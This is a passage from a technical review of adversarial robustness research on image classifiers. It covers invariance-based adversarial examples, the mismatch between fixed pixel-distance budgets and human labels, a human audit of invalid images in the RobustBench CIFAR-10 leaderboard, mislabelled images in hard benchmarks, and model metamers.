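| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then people's labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Standard, then both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

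The first two rows reproduce the main finding with a fixed network design. Adversarial training raised ordinary robustness from 0% to 89% but cut agreement with people from 80% to 58%.

Even 58% agreement with people may overstate how well the adversarially trained network detects the changes they see. If the 100 hand-made digits include 50 at each budget, people kept the original label on about 43 of them, so a network that never changed its answer would match people on those 43.

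Training on the algorithm's labels cut the standard network's accuracy on ordinary digits to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. People's labels worked clearly better but didn't solve the problem. After further training on them, the adversarially trained network agreed with people more often, 67% of the time, but lost over a third of its robustness. The standard network's accuracy fell slightly on the kind of digit the training was meant to help with.

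The best compromise came from mixing the two kinds of example throughout training, with people's labels on the relabelled digits. This gave 79% robustness and 71% agreement with people. Whether that is an improvement depends on which attacks the model will face. If a fraction ψ of them are invariance examples and the rest are conventional, Rauter and colleagues score a model as

ψ × (agreement with people) + (1 − ψ) × (robustness).

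The mixed network has the highest score when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. The adversarially trained network is better below that range, and the standard network is better above it.

No training method beat the standard network's 80% agreement with people. Results also varied a good deal during training. After 923 rounds, for instance, the mixed network had reached 87% robustness and 76% agreement, well above its final scores. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping early to take advantage of this, but choosing the stopping point after seeing the test results would overstate the benefit. They also note that they used one dataset, one network and only 500 relabelled digits, so their study is weak evidence that a larger relabelled set would fail.

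Tramèr and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no human labels. During training, the attacker rotated and shifted each digit slightly before adding the usual perturbation. Networks trained this way matched people more often on the label-changing digits at 0.4, although those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network. The networks also became harder to train as the budget grew. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this, because an attacker with a large budget can produce digits that people would say are mislabeled.

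### Photographs

The digit algorithm compares images pixel by pixel. That makes sense for centred digits on a plain background, but two photographs of the same kind of object can differ at almost every pixel. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues offered only indirect evidence that photographs have the same problem. Some researchers were trying to make CIFAR-10 models robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 32/255, and others had already shown that changes of this size could turn a picture of one class into a picture of another. In an earlier experiment, changes of 25/255 had reliably misled human labellers.

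More recent studies have looked for altered photographs that people no longer recognise but a model still labels the same way. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, the altered image must be at least a set ℓ2 distance from the original and still receive the same label from the model. The program repeatedly adjusts the image to make that label more probable, and moves it further away whenever it gets too close to the original. On CIFAR-10, the network kept the right label with almost complete confidence at every distance, even when the image looked like coloured noise.

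Five people labelled these pictures in a pilot study. They were right on 85% of the unaltered pictures, 88% at a distance of 2.5, 63% at 5 and 8% at 16. Each distance had only 12 to 23 answers, so the figures are rough. At the largest distance, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Most of these pictures are therefore not invariance adversarial examples in Tramèr's sense, which requires people to agree on a new label. The distances are far larger than the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

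An adversarially trained network that kept 45% accuracy under conventional attacks was just as vulnerable to the 2026 attack as an undefended one. The undefended network did best on the digit images, but the two attacks work differently. The digit algorithm doesn't use the model, so its images test how a model responds to a change that matters to people. The 2026 attack searches for changes that leave a particular network's label the same. A standard network evidently allows many such changes, even though small changes in other directions easily alter its label.

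In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, a study of ImageNet categories, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can even help. They searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference photograph but produced nearly the same response in the network's output for a category, such as "cup". An image generator produced the candidates, and an evolutionary algorithm kept improving the most successful ones. The researchers measured the difference from the reference in pixels or in the network's activations at a middle or late layer.

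Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 categories. They recognised images from a robust ResNet-50 more often than images from a standard one, wherever the researchers measured the difference. This advantage was largest when the difference was measured in pixels and shrank towards the late layer. People had to choose a category, so a wrong answer could mean that they saw a different object or nothing recognisable.

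This is compatible with the digit results because of the distances involved. When Tausani and colleagues ran the pixel search on a larger set of categories, using the robust network and synthetic reference images, the resulting images were at an average ℓ2 distance of 271, about twice the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training holds a network's answer constant only within a small region around each training image, where it can make the network insensitive to changes that matter to people. Much further away, a robust network may well depend on more human-like features than a standard one. Tramèr and colleagues mention a similar finding by other researchers, who struggled to find images that people label differently but that produce nearly the same internal output in a robust model.

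None of these studies repeats the digit experiment on photographs by making a small change that leads a panel to agree on a new label while the model keeps the old one. Fort turned a house into a road, but the model changed its answer along with the audience. Tramèr and colleagues thought that this conflict had not yet appeared in photographs because nobody could train models robust enough to ignore changes large enough to alter people's labels. They suggested that a mildly robust model might help to generate suitable images, and Gaziv and colleagues later used such models to change what people reported. But most of their changes to the images were larger than any that the models had been trained to withstand.

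## Why a fixed pixel distance cannot follow human categories

Tramèr and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation for why robust models missed the changes that people saw in the digits. Adversarial training applies one distance limit to every image and every kind of change. People's labels don't follow such a limit, because a small change in the right place can turn one object into another, while a larger change spread over the picture may leave the label the same.

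### The smallest change that alters a label

For an image x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that leads people to give the image a different label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

Here O is the labelling oracle, which outputs ⊥ for images that nobody can label, so a change that merely ruins the picture doesn't count. An experiment can only put an upper limit on ε*. Changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, so ε* for that digit is at most 20 in the ℓ0 norm, but a different change of 15 pixels might also work.

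Replacing the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size, added to the original photograph, was imperceptible. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but an ℓ2 budget either allows both changes or forbids both.

Swapping one small object for another changes a picture by only a small ℓ2 distance, because that distance depends on how much of the picture changes. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. If the new object differs from the old one by a similar amount per pixel but covers only 2% of the picture, the distance is about 130 × √0.02, or 18. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in any collection of photographs that includes small objects.

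The ℓ∞ norm has the same weakness. In a 2018 experiment, a patterned change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet category. Random noise of that size has no such effect.

### A budget that is too small or too large

A distance is aligned with the labelling oracle if every image that shares x's label is closer to x than every image that doesn't. In symbols,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

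When a distance breaks this rule, no single budget works. Suppose the pineapple swap is the smallest change that alters people's label for the goldfinch photograph, so ε* is 19, and people still see a goldfinch under random noise of length 25. Training with a budget of 15 excludes that noise, so it may still fool the model. Raising the budget to 25 includes the noise, but it also includes the pineapple swap, so the model is trained to label a picture of a pineapple "goldfinch".

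With the large budget, a model that fully meets the training goal must be wrong about the pineapple. With the small budget, failure on the noise is less certain, because nothing in the training prevents the model from handling it correctly.

A similar problem arises with text classifiers. *Balanced Adversarial Training*, a 2022 paper on language models, calls a model fickle if it changes its answer when a synonym replaces a word, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when an antonym replaces a word. Either replacement may change only one word, so a limit on the number of changed words can't distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

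### Why a better distance is hard to build

A distance aligned with human categories would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. They do this by showing how to turn either one into the other.

An aligned distance for handwritten digits gives a perfect classifier, which stores one labelled example of each digit and gives a new image the label of the nearest example. If people read the new image as a 3, alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is closer than the other nine examples, so the label is always right. A perfect classifier also gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

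The lemma doesn't rule out a useful approximation. Alignment is a very strict condition, because it requires a thin, slanted 3 to be closer to a thick, upright 3 than to any 8. Adversarial training requires much less. It needs only a region around each training image in which people's label stays the same. A distance that usually matches people's judgments of nearby changes could help, just as an imperfect classifier can.

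One alternative to pixel distance is LPIPS, which compares a network's internal activations for two images, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used it in place of a pixel norm to define which changes a model should withstand. However, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images such metrics score as closer to a third, while people's judgements stay the same. Learned distances can therefore have the same oversensitivity they were meant to help reduce in other models.

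### Why test scores miss the problem

A model can misclassify many images close to the test images and still score well, because the test set doesn't contain them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took standard image collections and measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest such distance in each collection.

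| Collection | Typical budget | Smallest distance between differently labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy examples, and Restricted ImageNet also has a handful of these.

Yang and colleagues used these gaps to argue that a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. They proved that if differently labelled images are always at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every test image correctly, even after any change of up to r. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 steps out of 255, more than three times the usual limit. They concluded that current training methods, not the task itself, cause the loss of accuracy.

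Their proof is sound, but it concerns test labels. An MNIST 3 altered by up to 0.3 must still be at least 0.437 from every digit of another class in the collection, so the nearest-class rule will label it 3. Yet when Tramèr's team redrew digits by hand within that distance, people gave 26% of them a new label, and the rule would be wrong about every one of those. The gaps in the table measure how far apart the collected images are, but they don't show how people would label the images that lie between them.

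MNIST has no images in these spaces because its makers centred and straightened the digits, and nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite number of such digits might not include the ones they altered. A model can therefore fit the training data with a budget well above ε* without encountering a counterexample.

Even where a robust classifier exists, a program may be unable to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any amount of training data, some families of tasks have a perfectly robust classifier and a perfectly accurate one that is easy to learn, yet every learning method averages below 51% robust accuracy on them. That is hardly better than guessing between two classes. The theorem concerns specially constructed tasks, so it does not show that robust classifiers for photographs are this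 hard to learn.

### A feature that is too robust

The certified MNIST model not only fit its training data but also kept the test label on new digits. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the data contain features that predict the test label and survive large changes, but differ from the features people use. They call these overly robust features and built a toy task to show how one could arise.

Each input in the toy task is a list of numbers, and its true class is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number, x₁, is +½ for one class and −½ for the other, and people's label is simply its sign. The second number, x₂, is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class with probability

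(1 + 1/k) / 2.

In the real world, k is large. If k is 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, which makes it practically useless. Cleaning up a dataset is assumed to remove unusual examples and lower k to 1 + α, where α is small. If α is 0.1, the match rises to (1 + 1/1.1) / 2, or about 95.5%. The remaining numbers are noisy features, each weakly correlated with the class, and the dataset also contains a few random labelling mistakes.

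A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is now about 95% accurate on the cleaned data. It also withstands any ℓ∞ change up to 0.99, because moving +1 or −1 by that much can't reverse its sign. But people's label depends on x₁, which changes sign once the change exceeds 0.5. Subtracting 0.6 from both numbers gives this result:

| | x₁ | x₂ | People's label | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
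| Original | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1 | +1 |
| Altered | −0.1 | +0.4 | −1 | +1 |

An attacker can do the same to every input that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier would score about 95% robust accuracy on the usual measure for a budget of 0.99, even though an attack within that budget can reduce the classifier's agreement with people to zero.

Real digits seem to have features like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues suggest, as an example, the number of pixels brighter than one half, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST but is probably of little use for recognizing 8s in general. A change of 0.4 can't move a fully black or white pixel across the halfway mark, so the count stays the same.

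The paper also uses the toy task to argue that tiny changes to the noisy features easily fool the most accurate classifier, but this part of the proof doesn't seem to work as written. Since x₁ alone determines people's label and the labelling mistakes are random, a classifier that uses only x₁ is as accurate as possible, and no change smaller than 0.5 can fool it. The paper mentions another version of the task, in which x₁ is hard to learn, that might repair the argument. The problem doesn't affect the result about x₂.

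### Randomising what should not matter

One remedy in the toy task is to randomise x₂ and the noisy features during training, so that only x₁ still predicts the class and the model has to use it. This is a form of data augmentation, which means changing training examples in ways that should not affect their label.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this remedy by adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST. For each training digit, they chose ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran a 40-step ℓ∞ attack on each transformed image, and trained on the most damaging result. This improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less than an undefended network did.

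Training with budgets of 0.25 or more worked only if it started from a network trained at 0.2 and the budget then rose in small steps. The theory predicts this because rotating and shifting digits fills some of the empty space between classes, so a large budget requires the network to give conflicting answers for similar images.

The improvement may come partly from the training resembling the test, since the researchers' algorithm for altering digits also used rotations and shifts. This augmentation still leaves some overly robust features in place, such as the number of bright pixels, which barely changes when an 8 is turned or moved.

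*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) also tries to make robust models less invariant. It attributes part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training to internal responses that change too little under perturbation, and adds a training goal that encourages more change. It aims to improve the balance between ordinary accuracy and ordinary robustness, both scored against test labels.

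### Letting the limit depend on the image

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues had already proposed counting a change as adversarial only if people would still give the image the same label. They proved that under this definition, robustness and accuracy do not conflict when accuracy is measured against people's labels. With the usual definition, their proof also requires that almost no image have a differently labelled neighbour within the budget. The budget must therefore be below ε* for almost every image, so their result is compatible with the dilemma that Tramèr's group later described.

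Training on their definition would require knowing how people would label every candidate image, which is possible only in an artificial setting. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a linear model in which a single direction determines the label. An attacker who changes an input only at right angles to that direction can never change its label, but no such direction is known for photographs.

Several researchers have instead tried to estimate a suitable limit for each image from the data. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a model is sometimes justified in changing its answer under a small perturbation, and that the required robustness should adapt to the data around each point. They prove that augmenting the training data on this principle still lets a nearest-neighbour classifier learn the right labels, provided every input has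 one definite label. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also varies the size of the region around each point where the model's answer should stay the same, and proves that a classifier can be robust throughout these regions and remain as accurate as the best possible classifier. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) applies the idea to robustness scores, which it adjusts because difficult or untypical images should be easier to push into another class.

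Knowing ε* for every image would not be enough if the limit were the same in all directions. A limit of 19 around the goldfinch photograph would exclude the pineapple, but it would also exclude harmless noise of length 25. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* therefore makes the limit depend on direction as well as on the image. Its measure, projected displacement, is how far a change moves an image towards another class, as a fraction of the distance to that class's boundary. The paper proves that the exact form of this measure gives every label-changing perturbation a score above 1, so a model could keep its label under every perturbation scoring up to 1 without contradicting the true labels.

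The exact form requires knowing where people's categories end, which is the information that was missing in the first place. In practice, the program stores 50 training images from each class and assumes that the boundary lies halfway to each stored image of another class. For a change δ to an image x, the score is the largest value, over those stored images x̃, of

(length of δ in the direction of x̃) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖).

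The researchers tested this on ImageNet with 150 combinations of severity and corruption, such as blur, noise or fog. A suitable limit allowed most of the corruptions while excluding changes that turned one photograph into another from a different class, which no ℓ∞ limit could do.

The label-changing perturbations in that test replaced the entire photograph. The practical measure would probably miss a smaller swap, such as the pineapple swap, which has a length of 19. If the stored images are about 130 away from the goldfinch photograph, the swap's score can be at most 19 / 65, or 0.29, so the measure would class it as safe. The score could reach 1 only if a stored image of another class were within 38 of the photograph. Users can supply outlines of the important objects, which might help, but someone has to draw them.

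*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* changes the training label as well as the limit. For changes that people should ignore, its method generates attacks with LPIPS and keeps the original label. For changes that might alter people's label, the training target is a blend of the model's predictions for the original and altered images. The paper also links an image's contrast to whether a label-changing attack exists within a given limit, which is another reason to expect ε* to vary between images.

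Some more recent work does not use this idea. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains a network on a range of budgets and makes its output depend on the budget, but its training formula keeps the original label at every budget. For budgets above ε*, this creates the same conflict as training with a single large budget.

### Categories that fill too much of the space

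Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different geometric explanation. They studied the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, most of which look nothing like a cat. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%.

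For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. A region with about 3,060 dimensions comes close to almost every point in the space. In a toy calculation with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rose to the maximum.

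On this account, excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity can have the same cause. An oversized "cat" region contains noise that people would never call a cat and also passes close to photographs of dogs. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, so a network could reduce both problems at once. The conflict that Tramèr and colleagues describe arises close to an image when the budget exceeds ε*, while Salvatore and colleagues describe the whole space of possible images, so the two accounts are compatible.

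The comparison with people is less secure because it estimates the human category from photographs in a dataset. People still recognise a cat when faint noise is added in any direction, so the set of images they call cats extends in all 3,072 directions, even if it is very thin in most of them. A fairer comparison would sample human and machine categories in the same way, by altering images and collecting labels from both people and machines.

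## Robustness benchmarks that include images people cannot label

Leaderboard scores also rely on the assumption that people would keep the original label after any change within the budget. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models on 10,000 images at its 8/255 budget with AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs. For each image, the programs search within the budget for a version that the model labels differently from the test set. The model gets a point only if it gives the unaltered image the test label and all four programs fail. No person looks at the altered images.

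Doubts about this way of scoring go back to at least 2018. Researchers already knew that two images can look alike without being close in an Lp norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) used human studies in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* to argue that two images can also be close without looking alike.

### An audit of 2,629 failures

In their 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked what people see in a leaderboard's altered images. Their network had scored 73.71% on the CIFAR-10 test, a record at the time, so it failed on 2,629 images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%, so it got 632 of those wrong even without an attack.

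Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of all 2,629 images. They chose from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked each answer as low or high confidence, working at their own pace over several days. They also labelled the clean versions, while GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled only the altered ones.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the test label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They did not accept a single hesitant answer, because it could be a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up about 28% of the network's failures and 7.27% of the test set.

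An invalid image is "deceptive" if the network and a majority of the people gave it the same wrong label. About 284 of the invalid images (39%) were deceptive. In the examples that Bartoldson and colleagues show, the altered pictures have features of birds, deer or dogs that the clean ones lack. Fort's house that became a road would also count as deceptive. The researchers call the other invalid images "ambiguous" because they show no clear object. The labelling oracle would return ⊥ for many of these, but the labellers did not have that option.

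There is a good case for leaving out ambiguous images, because no answer is clearly right. But when the network gives the same answer as most of the people on a deceptive image, it arguably deserves credit.

### From 73.71% to 79.49%

Bartoldson and colleagues recalculated the scores without the 727 invalid images. The average person gave the test label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 altered images, including about 1,574 of the valid ones.

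| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% |
| Average person | (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46% | (7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273 = 96.46% |

The network's score rises by almost six points although its answers do not change. If the deceptive images stayed in the test and the network got credit for agreeing with people, its score would be (7,371 + 284) / (9,273 + 284), or 80.1%.

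The human scores are calculated as if people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, although nobody labelled them. On the same assumption for GPT-4, its 1,160 correct labels on the other 2,629 images give it a score of 85.31%.

The assumption also affects the network's corrected score. The network is scored as correct on 7,371 images, but people might no longer give the test label for some of them. The audit could not find such cases because it removed invalid images only from the failures, which can only raise the score. If 28% of the successes were also invalid, removing them would return the score to 73.71%. The true share is probably much lower, since a change that removes the features people rely on should often fool a robust network too. Even so, 79.49% is better treated as an upper estimate.

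### What the labellers were doing

The web page for the study was headed "Guess the perturbed image!", and its instructions referred to deducing the label. Someone who saw a dog but suspected the picture had started as a horse could reasonably have answered "horse". The page also showed labellers running totals of how often they had been right and how often they had agreed with the network, so they could learn from their mistakes. The wording and the running totals probably made people better at recovering the test label than if they had simply been asked to name what they saw, and so made the count of invalid images too low.

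The validity rule works in the same direction. If all four labellers guessed at random among ten classes, at least two would be right about 5% of the time, and the image would pass as valid. An image also passes if one person is confidently right and the other two are confidently wrong, even though the majority label has changed.

Other features of the design could have made the count too high. The three labellers belonged to the team whose explanation was being tested, and with so few people, one person's habits in marking confidence could affect many images. The rule also does not depend on whether people could recognise the clean version. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the clean ones. Depending on whether this means percentage points or a proportion, people labelled between 85% and 89% of the clean versions correctly.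 That means they missed roughly 300 to 400 of these pictures without an attack, compared with about 950 after it. About a third of the human error that the paper attributes to invalid attacks may therefore come from pictures that were hard or badly labelled from the start.

The attack still caused most of the drop in accuracy. Every labeller's accuracy fell by at least 21%, even though nobody had to answer quickly. The changes to these images were within a leaderboard's limit on perturbation size, unlike most of those in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment.

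As Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the human score of 90.46% indicates only how often the original class was still visible. It does not measure how robust people are, because AutoAttack altered the images to fool the network, not people. An attack designed to mislead people within the same budget might succeed more often.

The results may not carry over to larger pictures. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so an animal's head may cover a few pixels, and small changes to them can matter a great deal. The researchers leave open how common invalid images are in other benchmarks. The share of invalid images should depend on the network under attack, because changes guided by a standard model have little effect on what people report, so researchers cannot simply reuse one network's list of invalid images for another.

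### A limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues began the audit because they wanted to explain a prediction. They had trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted this formula to the resulting loss:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The fit put E at 0.48 for synthetic images of perfect quality. A separate straight-line fit converts loss to accuracy:

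accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

This gives a limit of 89.8%, close to the human score of 90.46%. The researchers took this as support for their view that invalid images make a perfect score impossible. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears. A more complex formula, fitted to more of the training runs, put E at 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8% on the same line. Both predictions extend well beyond the data, since the best network had reached only 74%. The human score comes from images made to fool that network, and attacks on a network near the limit would produce different images. Invalid images set some limit below 100%, but these calculations don't establish that it is 90%.

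If attacks during testing can change what people see, attacks during adversarial training might too. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker attack used for training altered an image of a horse so that it looked like either a dog or a horse, but the training label remained "horse".

### Failures in unaltered benchmarks

Looking only at a model's failures can also turn up bad labels in unaltered images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied benchmarks whose makers create a harder test by keeping the pictures that existing models get wrong. A model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the stored label is wrong, so the makers may wrongly assume that these pictures are difficult.

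Guo ran 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled in two separate projects. In the project that serves as the main standard, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object and named it. An image's original ImageNet label counts as wrong if none of the boxed objects belongs to that class. The table shows the results when the test keeps only the images that some or all of the classifiers get wrong.

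| Images kept | Share of all images | Stored label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | About 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers in one group get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

The rate climbs because models rarely all fail on a correctly labelled picture. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the full set, c the share of wrongly labelled images that the filter keeps, and f the share of all images that it keeps. The share of wrong labels among the kept images is then

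θ = π × c / f.

With the figures from the last row, c comes to about 21%. The filter kept fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images, so a wrongly labelled image was about 12 times as likely to remain as a correctly labelled one. Only 11% of the remaining images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the 66 classifiers could name, which is the kind of picture makers of hard tests want.

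The second relabelling project gives an even higher rate in the last row, 69%, compared with 15.7% for all images. For 14% of the images, the two projects disagree about whether the stored label is right, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase appears in both.

CIFAR-10 has far fewer wrong labels. About 50 people have labelled each test image, and their most common answer differs from the stored label for only 0.8% of the images, or about 80. In Guo's strictest tests, with accurate classifiers, just 13 to 36 images remained, and about half were mislabelled. The 80 or so contradicted labels can account for at most about 11% of the 727 invalid images in the adversarial audit. Some of the others may have been hard to recognise from the start, but the attack must have made many of them invalid.

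The effect appears in at least one published benchmark. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that a model could not classify from any of 324 crops. About half come from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of those had no correct answer among those the benchmark accepts. ImageNet-A also began with pictures that a model got wrong, but its makers then had people select clear pictures of single objects. One annotator who checked 200 of the images judged 10% of the labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole, but could not decide on 60 images. Human checking after the filter may have removed many of the errors.

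Guo also tried two ways of correcting the scores on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard. Accepting the new labels alongside the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the classes that annotators had found in each picture raised it by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3% on a slightly smaller set, because this method stopped counting predictions that matched wrong labels as correct. The adversarial audit rechecked only the predictions that had been scored as wrong, so the six-point gain on CIFAR-10 has not been tested in this way. That gain need not shrink as much, because the two kinds of benchmark are quite different.

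### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the network from the audit was still first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for perturbations of up to 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy. A variant by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), which adds a step to reduce small variations in the network's internal activations, was second. The step raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered the variant's accuracy to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy.

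The record holder therefore depends on the attack used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only AutoAttack and names the variant the most robust model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) follows the leaderboard in ranking the original network first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network of a different design, but that network does not appear in the April table.

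Bartoldson and colleagues proposed having people identify invalid images so that benchmarks could exclude them, but RobustBench has no column or filter for such images, and no other benchmark appears to have adopted the idea. *SCOOTER* uses human judges, but for unrestricted attacks. It also cleans up its ImageNet photographs in advance and calls for starting images that the target model classifies easily, so that an attacker gets no successes "for free".

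Cost is one obstacle. An attack produces new images for every model, so people would have to label thousands of pictures for each new benchmark entry. The 2024 audit required 15,774 human labels for a single network, including labels for the clean versions of the images.

The invalid images could affect the ranking as well as the scores. Those found for the first model in the April table make up 7.27% of the test set, which is more than the 6.4 points separating the first and tenth models. Removing them might change the order, or it might lower every model's error count by a similar amount. Finding out would require the same audit for the other nine models.

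## Images a model cannot tell apart from a photograph

A budget limits how much an attack can change a benchmark photograph. Without this limit, experimenters can look for any image that a network processes in the same way as the photograph, however different the two look to people. Such an image is called a model metamer. The term comes from research on colour vision, in which metamers are lights that contain different wavelengths but look the same because they produce the same response in all three types of colour sensor in the human eye.

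Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) used images that matched at an inner layer, but checked only informally what people saw in them. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) measured how well people recognised metamers generated from individual layers of image and speech networks. People could recognise metamers from early layers but not from deeper ones, as reported in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the test on many more models in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

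### From noise to a match

A network processes an image in stages. Each stage turns the numbers from the previous stage into new numbers, called activations. Suppose one stage only averages neighbouring pixels in pairs. A pair with values of 10 and 30 gives 20, and so does a pair with values of 20 and 20. No later stage can recover the difference, because this stage passes on only the 20. The two pairs are therefore metamers for this stage and every later one.

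Real stages are far too complicated for anyone to work out their metamers by hand, so Feather and colleagues searched for them with a program. It first runs a photograph through the network and records the activations A at the chosen stage. It then runs an image of random noise through the same network, records the activations A′, and calculates the mismatch:

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The program then nudges the pixels of the noise image in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest, and repeats this 24,000 times without changing the network. The largest allowed nudge halves every 3,000 repetitions, so the search makes coarse changes first and fine ones later. Feather and colleagues started from noise to avoid favouring any particular object.

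The activations never match exactly, so each image had to pass two checks. The match had to be better than chance on three measures, judged against a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to give the metamer and the photograph the same label out of 16. The activations of successful metamers typically had a correlation close to 1 with those of the photograph.

### Why the test uses recognition

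If a network discards only information that people don't use to name objects, people should be able to name the object in every one of its metamers. If nobody can recognize the dog in a metamer of a dog photograph, the network has discarded information that people need.

Passing the test proves much less, because a program that copied its input unchanged would also pass. For that program, the only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself. Failing the test is also limited evidence against a network, because the brain might contain the same features alongside others. The network's features would then be real but not enough to explain how people recognise objects.

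The traditional test for metamers is whether people can tell two stimuli apart. Feather and colleagues considered this too strict for a network trained on a single task. People can distinguish a photograph of a sitting dog from one of a standing dog but call both "dog", and a network that only has to name objects may not need information about pose. The researchers therefore asked people to do the network's task. Any metamer that people cannot name would also fail the traditional test, because people could easily distinguish it from the original photograph.

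Early stages discard little information, so their metamers are usually near copies of the photograph and can pass the recognition test for that reason. Late-stage metamers differ visibly from the photograph, so they pass only if people recognise the object despite the differences.

### Ten standard models

Feather and colleagues started with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Online participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from one stage, so nobody could identify a difficult metamer by remembering an easier version.

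The first experiment had 22 participants and used five networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and CORnet-S. The second had 21 participants and used five networks trained on larger collections, including two trained to match images with captions. Feather and colleagues made metamers from five to nine stages of each network.

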